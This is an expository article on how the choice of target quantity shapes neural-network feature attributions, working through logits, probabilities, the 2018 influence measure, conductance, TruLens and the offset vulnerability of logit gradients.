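# Choosing what to explain in a neural network: quantities of interest over outputs and internal activations

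## What it means to explain a number computed by a network

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a machine-learning model. Given a trained model and one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, they assign each part of the input a number for its share in the result. The result has to be a single number, but neural networks usually produce more than one. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes returns a thousand scores, and a language model returns a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. So before any method can run, somebody has to pick one of these numbers or combine several into one. The chosen number is called the quantity of interest, or simply the target. Papers often mention this choice only briefly, although it can determine which parts of the input get the credit.

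### From layers to probabilities

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied an image classifier whose last two layers had 4,096 and 1,000 activations. The final 1,000 were scores, one for each class in the ImageNet recognition challenge.

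These raw final scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax turns the whole list of logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Language models end the same way. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) write the logits as z = Wy. Here y is the hidden state (the list of activations at the last position in the text), and W is a matrix with one row for each token (a word or part of a word).

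A toy network with two inputs, a and b, and three classes is enough to show most of what matters:

- z₁ = 2a + b (sports car)
- z₂ = 2a − b (convertible)
- z₃ = 0 (a third class)

With a = b = 1, the logits are 3, 1 and 0, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change these probabilities, so a logit's value matters for the prediction only relative to the others. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here z₁ − z₂ = 2, so "sports car" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "convertible". The log-probability of a class, log p₁ = z₁ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) for the first class, depends on every logit. In the toy network it is 3 − 3.17 = −0.17.

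Sometimes the interest lies in the whole list of probabilities. The standard measure of how far one distribution p lies from another, p′, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / p′ₖ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Setting a to 0 in the toy network changes the probabilities to 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, a KL divergence of 0.15 from the original. Setting b to 0 instead changes them to 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, a divergence of 0.32. By this measure, b matters about twice as much as a, even though a has twice the weight of b in the sports-car logit.

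### Dividing credit for one number

The simplest attribution is a derivative. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear class score, in which the size of each pixel's weight measures that pixel's importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. Its weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass through the network computes them all.

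A single backward pass gives the derivatives of only one number. The derivatives of several outputs form a table, the Jacobian, with one row for each output and one column for each input. Liu and colleagues note that computing the full Jacobian of a language model's hidden state y takes as many backward passes as y has entries, which can be a lot of computation for a modern model. They instead choose a direction v in the space of hidden states and differentiate the single number vᵀy in one pass. A bigger problem than the computation is probably that credit must be credit for some amount. A score of 3 can be divided into shares, but the list (3, 1, 0) can't be until someone decides how much each entry counts.

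Derivatives describe only what small changes do. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case where this goes wrong: F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. F climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so x receives no credit, yet moving x from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire change in F. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information (a black image, for instance), and accumulates derivatives along the straight line between the two:

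IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable case the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, the distance is 2, and x gets its full credit of 1. In general the attributions satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to the change in the quantity:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they recommend checking the total every time.

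Shapley values come from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who turn up that day. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of the extra profit that employee brings, over every possible group of colleagues. With d employees in all,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

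where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. For a network, the features take the place of employees and the quantity of interest takes the place of profit. One common way to compute v(S) is to keep the features in S at their actual values and move the rest to a baseline. Here too v must return a single number. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), brought several existing attribution methods under this scheme. The number of possible sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice people estimate Shapley values by sampling or by shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

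Two methods can divide the same change in a quantity of interest differently among the variables. Sundararajan and colleagues take F = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller variable all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each variable 1/2. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

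### The quantity of interest and the chain rule

*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines a quantity of interest in general terms as a differentiable function q(f(x)) that returns a single number, where f is a network that maps an input x to a list of outputs. The documentation page *Attribution Parameterization*, for the explanation library TruLens, describes it more plainly as "a scalar number that is being explained". The function q may pick out one logit, subtract one logit from another, or convert the logits to a probability.

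The quantity being explained can be a function q(h(x)) of the activations h(x) at an internal layer, and need not involve the network's final output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework for methods that withhold features and record the effect, allows the target to be a prediction, a loss, a hidden layer or any other node in the computation. These methods don't require q to be differentiable, since they only evaluate it. Gradient methods do require this. A target such as "1 if the predicted class is sports car, otherwise 0" has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient method would treat every feature as irrelevant.

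The two numbers in a difference can come from separate inputs. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for reward models, networks that score the quality of a language model's answers with one number. A reward model has no competing tokens, so the library explains the difference between the rewards for a preferred answer and a worse one.

How q shapes an explanation is easiest to see from the chain rule of calculus. For a quantity computed from the logits,

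∂q/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂q/∂zₖ) × (∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)

Only the first factor depends on q, since the second is the network's Jacobian. Choosing a quantity of interest therefore means choosing how much weight each row of the Jacobian gets. For q = z₁ in the toy network, the weights are (1, 0, 0), and for q = z₁ − z₂ they are (1, −1, 0). When q is a nonlinear function of the logits, such as a probability, the weights change from one input to the next.

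The formula for an internal layer has the same form, with the activations hⱼ in place of the logits. For example, a linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept from a layer's activations. Its output is w·h(x) plus a constant, so the weights in the formula are the entries of w. The formula includes nothing the network computes after that layer, so the explanation would be the same if the later layers were random.

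When the weights on the logits sum to zero, any offset common to all the logits cancels. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which breaks a language model's token scores down into internal features, relies on this cancellation in the margin between two tokens. Softmax probabilities are also unaffected by such an offset, but a single logit changes with it. For example, adding 5a to every logit of the toy network leaves each probability the same for every input, but raises the derivative of z₁ with respect to a from 2 to 7. The derivatives of z₁ − z₂ stay the same. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have different explanations when the target is one logit, which is a problem if the goal is to explain the prediction.

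### The quantity, the features and the inputs

Besides choosing q, an explanation requires choosing which features can receive credit and over which inputs the method takes derivatives or makes comparisons. These choices are easy to confuse because changing any one of them can change the explanation of the same network. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) made each an explicit setting of the influence measure they proposed in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. The quantity defines what is being explained, and a distribution of inputs defines whether the explanation covers one photograph, all photographs of cats, or a whole dataset. Credit can go to pixels or to units inside the network. The TruLens library likewise has separate settings for the layer that supplies the quantity, the layer that receives the credit, and the layer where inputs are sampled.

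*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how an explanation depends on which features are eligible to receive credit. In its example, a language model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and the quantity of interest is a score for the last word, "noir". If every earlier token is eligible, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which the model has just written. If only the English prompt is eligible, and the French words stay in the input but receive no credit, the credit concentrates on "black". Both results are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the first that the English sentence hardly mattered.

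Most problems with the choice of inputs come from the baseline. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, written in two equivalent ways, one coding "male" as 0 and the other as 1. Against a baseline of all zeros, the same man's gender gets a credit of 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second. The prediction and the quantity being explained are the same in both cases, but the baseline's gender is male under the first coding and female under the second. Using average values as the baseline removes the discrepancy.

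In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) distinguish the effects of the baseline and the path in methods like Integrated Gradients. Changing the baseline x′ changes the total to explain, F(x) − F(x′). A different path between the same endpoints keeps this total and can only move credit between features, and only if the features interact. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, all paths give the same attributions.

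### The toy network under different targets

The toy network is linear, so the choice of method hardly matters and the effect of the target is easy to see. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives two natural attributions for a linear model: the coefficient of each feature, and the coefficient times the feature's value. The two are equal when a = b = 1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, with a baseline of zero, also give these numbers.

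| Quantity of interest | Credit to a | Credit to b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ (sports car) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| z₂ (convertible) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| z₁ − z₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| z₁ − z₃ | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a measures how clearly the picture shows wheels and b how clearly it shows a fixed roof. With the sports-car logit as the target, the wheels get twice as much credit as the roof. With the difference between sports car and convertible as the target, the roof gets all the credit, because the wheels raise both scores by the same amount. The third row is the first minus the second. Sundararajan and colleagues list this property, linearity, among their axioms. It requires the attributions for a weighted sum of functions to be the same weighted sum of the functions' separate attributions.

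The earlier experiment of setting an input to 0 supports this. Without a, "sports car" remains 7.4 times as probable as "convertible"; without b, the two are tied. The network does use wheels, despite the zero. Removing a cuts the sports-car probability from 0.844 to 0.665, and the third class gains what the two kinds of car lose. The evidence common to both cars is missing from the explanation only because the comparison is between cars, and it is fully included when the comparison is with the third class. The first and last rows are identical because z₃ is constant in this network, so explaining the plain logit is the same as explaining its difference from z₃.

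### The class logit as a default

Much of the literature chooses the quantity to explain by convention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of methods that split a prediction into contributions from each feature, defines f as the logit of the class in question when a problem has several classes. Kavak and Wachinger also use the logit in their comparison of 15 attribution methods. This is sensible for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether baselines or paths account for the gains of recent methods, and varying the target as well would have made the result harder to interpret. However, their rankings apply to explaining a logit and may or may not carry over to other quantities.

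The convention is also not uniform. Sundararajan and colleagues define Integrated Gradients for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, and they print softmax scores beside their example images. Nguyen's table of settings lists the log-probability as the classifier's score. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution give the gradient formulas for an unspecified f(x), then use the output probability for removing tokens. A student who used a logit for f would be comparing an explanation of the logit with an explanation of the probability.

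In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey first ask authors to state the scalar output, such as a logit, a probability or a loss, and then the features and the baseline. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When two methods conflict, they advise first checking that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, since a mismatch may cause some of the apparent disagreement.

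*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attribution methods on a linear classifier and a small neural network. Within each test, every method must explain the same function. That function is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), for the linear classifier and the raw score before conversion to a probability for the neural network. Because the two scales differ, the study compares rankings within each classifier and does not compare attribution sizes between them.

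## Why a sports car and not a convertible: the influence measure of 2018

The idea of making the quantity of interest an explicit setting comes from research on automated decisions about people. In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a way to measure how much an input such as age or gender affects a system that screens job applicants or predicts arrests. Their method replaces one input with a random value, drawn independently from the population, and records how much a chosen quantity Q changes:

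ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Here X is the real population and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same population with input i replaced. In their example, a moving company's classifier approves 20% of the women who apply. Replacing each woman's recorded gender with a random value leaves the approval rate unchanged, but doing the same to weight-lifting ability raises it. Lifting ability therefore has a negative influence on this quantity, and gender has none, even though it correlates with the decisions.

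The quantity of interest, Q, can be the probability that the system approves one particular person, the approval rate within a group, or the difference between the rates of two groups. Datta and colleagues showed how much the choice of Q matters with a classifier they trained on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex ranked ninth of 13 inputs by influence on the predictions, but third by influence on the gap between men and women, behind marital status and family relationship.

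Datta and Sen left images and speech for later work because single inputs there have no well-understood meaning. A census field such as "marital status" means the same thing for everyone, but a pixel may show a wheel in one photograph and sky in the next. Two years later, they took up this problem with Leino, Fredrikson and Li, and attributed the network's behavior to units inside it.

### A derivative averaged over chosen inputs

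Leino and colleagues describe an explanation by a slice, a quantity of interest and a distribution of interest. Let q(x) be the quantity of interest, written as a function of the input x. A slice is a pair of functions (g, h) such that

q(x) = g(h(x))

The function h computes a list of internal activations, z = h(x), and g computes the quantity from them. Any layer of a network gives a slice, with the earlier layers in h and the later ones in g. The influence of unit j is then

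χⱼ(q, P) = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x)) P(x) dx

One runs each input x through the first part of the network and takes the derivative of the quantity of interest with respect to unit j at the resulting activations. One then averages these derivatives over all inputs, weighted by P(x), the distribution of interest.

If P puts all its weight on one photograph, the influence is the derivative at that photograph. If P is uniform over the line between a baseline and an input, the measure is similar to Integrated Gradients. For the earlier function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the influence over the line from 0 to 2 is the average derivative, 1/2, which Integrated Gradients then multiplies by the distance of 2. Leino and colleagues omit this multiplication, and most of the later dispute about their measure is about that step.

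### Five axioms and what they prove

Many formulas could claim to measure influence. Leino and colleagues defend theirs with five axioms:

- Linear agreement: in a linear function, the influence of an input is its coefficient.
- Distributional marginality: if two functions have the same derivative with respect to an input wherever P puts any weight, the input has the same influence on both.
- Distribution linearity: the influence over a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of the separate influences.
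- Slice invariance: a unit's influence doesn't depend on how one cuts up the rest of the network, as long as the unit computes the same thing and affects the quantity in the same way.
- Preprocessing: if an internal unit reproduces an input perfectly, it has the same influence as that input.

Their first theorem concerns inputs only. It states that the average derivative over P is the only measure that satisfies linear agreement, distributional marginality and distribution linearity. The proof is short:

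1. Pick any point a and let P put all its weight there. Call the derivative of q with respect to xᵢ at that point c.
2. Construct a linear function with this slope, q′(x) = c·xᵢ. By linear agreement, the influence of xᵢ on q′ is c.
3. At a, the functions q and q′ have the same derivative with respect to xᵢ, and no other point has any weight. By distributional marginality, the influence of xᵢ on q is therefore also c.
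4. Any other distribution is a mixture of single points, each with its own weight. By distribution linearity, the influence over the mixture is the weighted average of the derivatives at those points.

The second theorem extends the result to internal units. Given a unit j, Leino and colleagues construct a new slice that passes along the whole input x unchanged, together with the activation zⱼ. Unit j computes the same thing in the new slice and has the same effect on the quantity, so its influence is the same by slice invariance. The preprocessing axiom lets them treat zⱼ as another input to the new slice, so the first theorem applies and the influence is again the average derivative.

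The proofs are sound, but the most debatable choice is in the axioms. The linear agreement axiom sets a feature's influence in a linear model equal to its coefficient, which rules out the other natural candidate, the coefficient times the feature's value. Someone who thinks a feature with the value zero should get no credit has no reason to accept this axiom, and the theorem doesn't hold without it.

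Distributional marginality seems easier to defend. Under this axiom, an explanation doesn't depend on how the network behaves on inputs that never occur, where its behavior is hard to predict. Leino and colleagues object to Integrated Gradients because its axioms don't restrict the explanation to realistic inputs. For example, the path from a black image to a photograph runs through a series of darkened photographs. But their own framework allows the same path as a distribution of interest, so the user is responsible for choosing realistic inputs.

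### Wheels, roofs and class experts

Leino and colleagues tested the measure on VGG16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For a photograph of a sports car, they measured the influence of units in an intermediate convolutional layer, conv4_1, where each unit responds to a limited region of the image. They first used the softmax probability of "sports car" as the quantity of interest, and the two most influential units corresponded to a wheel and the side of the car. When they changed the quantity to the probability of "sports car" minus the probability of "convertible", the most influential unit corresponded to the region with the hard top. The top unit for this comparison also corresponded to the roof in most of the other sports-car images they show.

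The toy network produced the same pattern, with wheels counting towards both kinds of car and only the roof separating them. But Leino and colleagues subtracted probabilities, while the toy example subtracted logits. Evidence common to both classes doesn't cancel exactly in a difference of probabilities. In the toy network, the derivatives of p₁ − p₂ are 0.06 for the wheels and 0.43 for the roof, while those of z₁ − z₂ are 0 and 2. The roof's derivative is still much larger, so the result in the car example probably doesn't depend on this choice. The car example is only an illustration, because people judged by eye whether the highlighted region made sense.

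In a second experiment, Leino and colleagues tested how well influence can be used to find the units that matter to the network's output. For images from five randomly chosen classes, they switched off units in VGG16's first fully connected layer, starting with the most influential, and tracked the output for the predicted class. They did the same with pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients. The output fell faster when they switched off internal units than when they switched off pixels.

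The comparison is weak evidence about which measure is better because it changes both the measure and what is removed. A unit near the end of the network may summarize evidence from the whole image, while a pixel carries very little, so removing 5% of the units is a much bigger intervention than removing 5% of the pixels. A fairer test would rank the same units by both measures.

The more informative comparison in this experiment is between ranking features by their influence measured on each image separately and ranking them by their mean influence over the class. The two rankings gave almost the same curve for internal units, but the class ranking did clearly worse for pixels, as one would expect when cars appear in different places. This supports the decision to look inside the network, because a unit that matters for one image of a class tends to matter for the others too.

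Leino and colleagues then asked whether a few such units were enough to recognize a class. They kept the units with the most positive and the most negative influence on the class probability, set the rest of the layer to zero, and called the resulting yes-or-no classifier an expert. For comparison, they built experts from the units with the highest average activation. In the table below, recall is the share of a class's images that a classifier recognizes.

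| Class | Recall of the full network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

An expert can outperform the full network despite losing most of a layer because it has to recognize only one class, and many of the discarded units support competing classes. Precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, was 1.0 for every classifier in the table, even though discarding those units would be expected to cause false alarms.

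Very small experts also did well. For one randomly chosen class, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69 with all 4,096 units of the layer. Using only the 32 units with the most positive influence raised it to 0.84, and the best score, 0.94, came from 512 positive and 512 negative units. High activation is evidently a poor guide to a unit's effect on a prediction, since experts chosen by activation needed at least half of the layer to match the full network, and those with around 1% of the units recognized nothing.

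The recall figures are best cases, because Leino and colleagues tried many sizes for each expert and reported those with the highest recall. More importantly, the results all come from a handful of classes in one network, which was already a few years old in 2018, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

### Conductance and the completeness dispute

A few months after the influence paper appeared, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a competing measure for internal units. Two of them had developed Integrated Gradients, and their measure, conductance, is the part of an Integrated Gradients attribution that flows through a given unit y:

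Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Both derivatives are evaluated along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The factor ∂F/∂y also appears in the influence measure. Conductance multiplies it by the rate at which y changes along the line, so a unit is credited only for its own changes. As a result, conductance satisfies completeness at every layer, meaning the values for all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

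Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chain of two functions, y = −x followed by F = y. As the input moves from the baseline x = 0 to x = 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The conductance of y is −1, which equals the change in output. The influence of y is +1. They consider this sign plainly wrong because y is the only unit in its layer and the output fell.

The influence of +1 is correct as a statement about sensitivity, because if y rises a little, F rises by the same amount. In this example y fell, which lowered F. An error arises only if someone reads the influence as y's share of the outcome.

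Influence looks much worse in the 2018 paper's experiments. The image tests used a version of the Inception network with 5,484 filters (groups of units that look for the same pattern at different places), and the text tests used a small network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed influence by averaging the derivatives along the line from the baseline.

| Test | Influence | Conductance |
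|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the effect of removing a filter, images | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with the effect of removing a filter, reviews | −0.43 | 0.88 |
| Images out of 100 that change label after removal of at most 10 top filters | 5 | 97 |
| Accuracy of a simple image classifier using 5 selected filters | 48.5% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of a simple image classifier using 20 selected filters | 72.5% | 87.8% |

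When filters were chosen by conductance, removing an average of 3.7 was enough to change the predicted label. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation for reviews to influence leaving out the values of the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network). Those values were mostly negative, so leaving them out reversed many of the signs.

However, removing a filter measures how much the filter contributes, not how sensitive the output is to it. Switching off a unit changes the output by approximately the derivative times the unit's activation. A unit with a large derivative and an activation near zero therefore ranks high by influence, but removing it barely changes the output. The derivative times the activation, a much cruder measure than conductance, had even higher correlations in the same tests, 0.92 for images and 0.99 for reviews. Dhamdhere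 and colleagues attribute this to the test, since removing filters one at a time is close to computing that product. The same reasoning explains at least part of conductance's advantage over influence.

The classifier tests don't have this problem. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose filters by their total importance over the training images of each class, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. Conductance did better than influence in almost every comparison. The exception was with 15 filters on the task of distinguishing five kinds of boats and other water vessels, where influence was slightly ahead (72.0% to 70.7%). But these tests measure how well the filters distinguish classes, which is related to sensitivity but not the same thing.

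Leino and colleagues replied in the published version of their paper that they found the insistence on completeness "difficult to get behind". In their terms, attribution is how much of the quantity a unit accounts for, and influence is how sensitive the quantity is to the unit. Amounts should add up to a total, but there is no obvious reason why sensitivities should.

They also point out that not all measures of contribution satisfy completeness. Game theorists use both the Shapley value, whose shares add up to the total, and the Banzhaf index, whose shares generally don't. Suppose that three voters decide by majority. A voter's Banzhaf index is the fraction of the other two voters' possible vote combinations in which that voter decides the outcome. This is 1/2 for each voter, so the three indices add up to 1.5. The Shapley value gives each voter 1/3, for a total of 1. How often a voter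 decides the outcome is still worth measuring, even though the sum over voters has no useful meaning.

Datta and Sen had viewed completeness more favorably in 2016. In their paper that year, Datta and colleagues chose the Shapley value to combine the effects of several inputs, and they called its version of completeness natural for explaining a single decision. They also described the Banzhaf index as a reasonable alternative in an appendix, so the later position isn't a reversal. The earlier choice is consistent with the view that completeness is right for some questions and irrelevant for others.

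Definitions alone can't settle the matter, because no measure can satisfy both linear agreement and completeness in general. Even for a linear function, the coefficients don't usually add up to the total change. The reply by Leino and colleagues is convincing on this point but fits their own experiments less well. Their removal curves and experts also set units to zero, which tests contribution. If influence is about sensitivity, the natural test would be to adjust each unit slightly and compare the resulting changes with the predictions.

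In a revised version of their paper, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) put more weight on axioms. They prove, for a simplified setting with discrete values, that the only methods satisfying linearity, completeness and zero credit for units without any effect are those that accumulate derivatives along paths through the hidden layer, or weighted combinations of such methods. They also show that the path has to depend on the earlier layers. Take F = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2. Let the hidden units be y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, so that F = √y₁ × y₂. A straight line through the hidden layer gives y₁ a share of 1/3 and y₂ a share of 2/3, which differ from the inputs' shares although each hidden unit depends on only one input. Conductance follows the curved path that the hidden units take and gives each of them 1/2.

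Conductance was slow to compute at first, so the removal test on images covered only 100 of them. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that a unit's total conductance equals a path version of Integrated Gradients on the hidden layer, which takes much less computation. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies this formulation to a language model that ranks search results. *Neuron Shapley* instead assigns Shapley values to filters, and the quantity it explains can be the performance of the whole network. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3 on ImageNet.

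### Can effects cancel in a class average?

The influence measure averages derivatives with their signs, so a positive effect on some images can offset a negative effect on others. Suppose the quantity is q = z₁ × z₂, where z₁ is 1 for every image in a class and z₂ is +1 for half of the images and −1 for the rest. The derivative with respect to z₁ equals z₂, so its average over the class is 0, even though setting z₁ to zero changes q by 1 on every image. Averaging the absolute values of the derivatives would give 1.

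Removing z₁ lowers q on half of the images and raises it on the others, so the class average of q doesn't change. The zero is therefore correct as a measure of the unit's average effect on the class score, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the network doesn't use the unit for the class.

Datta and colleagues had separate measures for these questions in 2016. Their measure of an input's influence on a group's approval rate is signed, so opposite changes can cancel. If randomizing the input turns ten approvals into refusals and ten refusals into approvals, its influence on the rate is zero. They also defined a measure that averages, over individuals, the probability that randomly replacing the input changes the person's outcome. This average can't be negative, so nothing cancels, and the same input would count as important. The 2018 formula has no unsigned counterpart.

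The evidence suggests that cancellation was not a big problem in these networks. In VGG16, removing units in order of their class average reduced the output at nearly the same rate as removing them in the order for each image. If many important units had helped on some images of a class and hurt on others, they would have ranked too low by class average, and the output would have fallen much more slowly. In the sentiment network, Dhamdhere and colleagues plotted the sign of each filter's conductance over about 4,000 sentences and found that most filters worked for either positive or negative sentiment, and very few had both signs.

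Neither result rules out cancellation elsewhere. The VGG16 curves cover only five classes and a layer close to the output, where units are likely to be specialized. The pixel results show what can happen at the input, although shifting positions alone could explain them. The sentiment result concerns conductance, whose signs can differ from those of the derivatives. A simple precaution is to compute the average absolute influence alongside the signed average. If the absolute average is large and the signed average is near zero, the unit's effect depends on the image, and a narrower distribution of interest might show what about the image matters.

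### TruLens: the parameters as code

Members of the Carnegie Mellon University group turned the framework into TruLens, an open-source library for networks written in TensorFlow, PyTorch or Keras. TruEra, the company where the developers later worked, oversaw its distribution. The library's central class, InternalInfluence, takes arguments that closely follow the 2018 paper: a model, one or two cuts that define the slice, a quantity of interest and a distribution of interest.

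TruLens' *Quantities of Interest* lists several ready-made quantities. A user can choose the score of a given class, the score of the network's top-ranked class, the difference between two classes' scores, or the activation of an internal channel. Another quantity, for image segmentation, subtracts the outputs below a threshold from those above it. For anything else, the user can write a function.

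To explain the logits of a network that outputs probabilities, the user moves the cut for the quantity back to the logit layer and changes nothing else. The TruLens advice for explaining an internal layer is to move only the cut that selects which layer receives credit, and to keep sampling inputs at the layer where the baseline makes sense.

TruLens handles the dispute over completeness with an option called multiply_activation, which multiplies each derivative by the corresponding activation. The library's *Attribution Methods* documentation describes this as a conversion from "influence space" to "attribution space". The option is on by default, so users get something closer to an attribution than to the measure that Leino and colleagues defended unless they switch it off to get plain influence. The code treats Integrated Gradients as a special case that assigns credit to the input layer,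 uses a straight line of 50 points as the default distribution, and has the multiplication switched on.

At an internal layer, multiplying influence by the activation doesn't give conductance. If y = x² and F = y², and x goes from 0 to 1, the average of ∂F/∂y along the path is 2/3. Multiplying that by the final activation of 1 still gives 2/3, but the conductance of y is 1, the whole change in F. Completeness at an internal layer requires multiplying the derivative at each step by the change in activation at that step, rather than multiplying the average derivative by the final activation.

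In July 2023, TruEra (2023) still released the attribution code separately, as version 0.13.4 of TruLens-Explain. By then the project also had a second part, TruLens-Eval, for testing applications built on language models. The TruEra project page came to present the evaluation tools before the explanation library.

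## Explaining a class score or a class probability in an image classifier

Leino and colleagues explained the softmax probability of "sports car", while Simonyan and colleagues and much of the later work on image classifiers explained the logit. The choice can change which pixels the explanation marks as important, even though the class with the highest logit always has the highest probability. There is also a serious argument that a single logit isn't worth explaining at all.

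### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take a classifier with logits zᵢ(x) and add an arbitrary function g(x) of the image to all of them:

z̃ᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) + g(x)

As in the earlier example of adding 5a, the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any function, the new gradient can be anything.

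In the toy network, let g = −2a. The three logits become b, −b and −2a, and the gradient of the sports-car logit changes from (2, 1) to (0, 1). The wheels now get no credit for "sports car", although the network's predictions are the same for every input. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a network from VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. They summed all the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. They applied Grad-CAM, which turns the gradients of a target at a convolutional layer into a heatmap over the image. In a photograph of a soccer ball on a field, the logit heatmaps for "soccer ball" and "maze" both highlighted the top left corner,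 as did the logit heatmap for a photograph of a dog. The heatmaps for the probabilities didn't change.

More training wouldn't repair the altered network, because the added term doesn't affect the training loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to that term is zero, so the weights of both networks would change in the same way. Lerma and Lucas suggest that an attacker could tamper with a published model like this, and nobody could tell from its predictions.

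Large offsets also occur in networks that nobody has altered. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which traces the outputs of language models back to the models' parts, reports raw logits of around −100 for the target token in GPT-2. Some attribution methods divide up the exact value of the quantity they explain, so their credits for such a logit would have to add up to about −100, which is mostly an arbitrary offset. The paper's remedy is to cancel the offset by subtracting the mean logit over the whole vocabulary, or by using the difference between two logits where there is a natural alternative to the target token.

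### Why trained networks still give readable gradients

The argument shows that logit gradients can be arbitrary, but in ordinary trained networks they usually aren't. They tend to highlight the object in the picture, and removing the pixels they rank highly does affect the output. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by reading the logits as a model of the images themselves:

p(x, i) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Z

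Here p(x, i) is the density of image x together with class i, and Z is a constant that makes the total equal to one. Computing the probability of a class given the image from this density gives back the usual softmax. If all classes are equally common, then

∇zᵢ(x) = ∇ log p(x | i)

On this reading, the gradient of the logit for class i shows which changes would make the image more typical of that class. Adding g(x) to every logit multiplies the density of each image by exp(g(x)), up to a constant. This changes which images have high density under the model but leaves the class probabilities the same. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that ordinary training happens to produce a density that resembles the real distribution of images, and that this is why the gradients look sensible.

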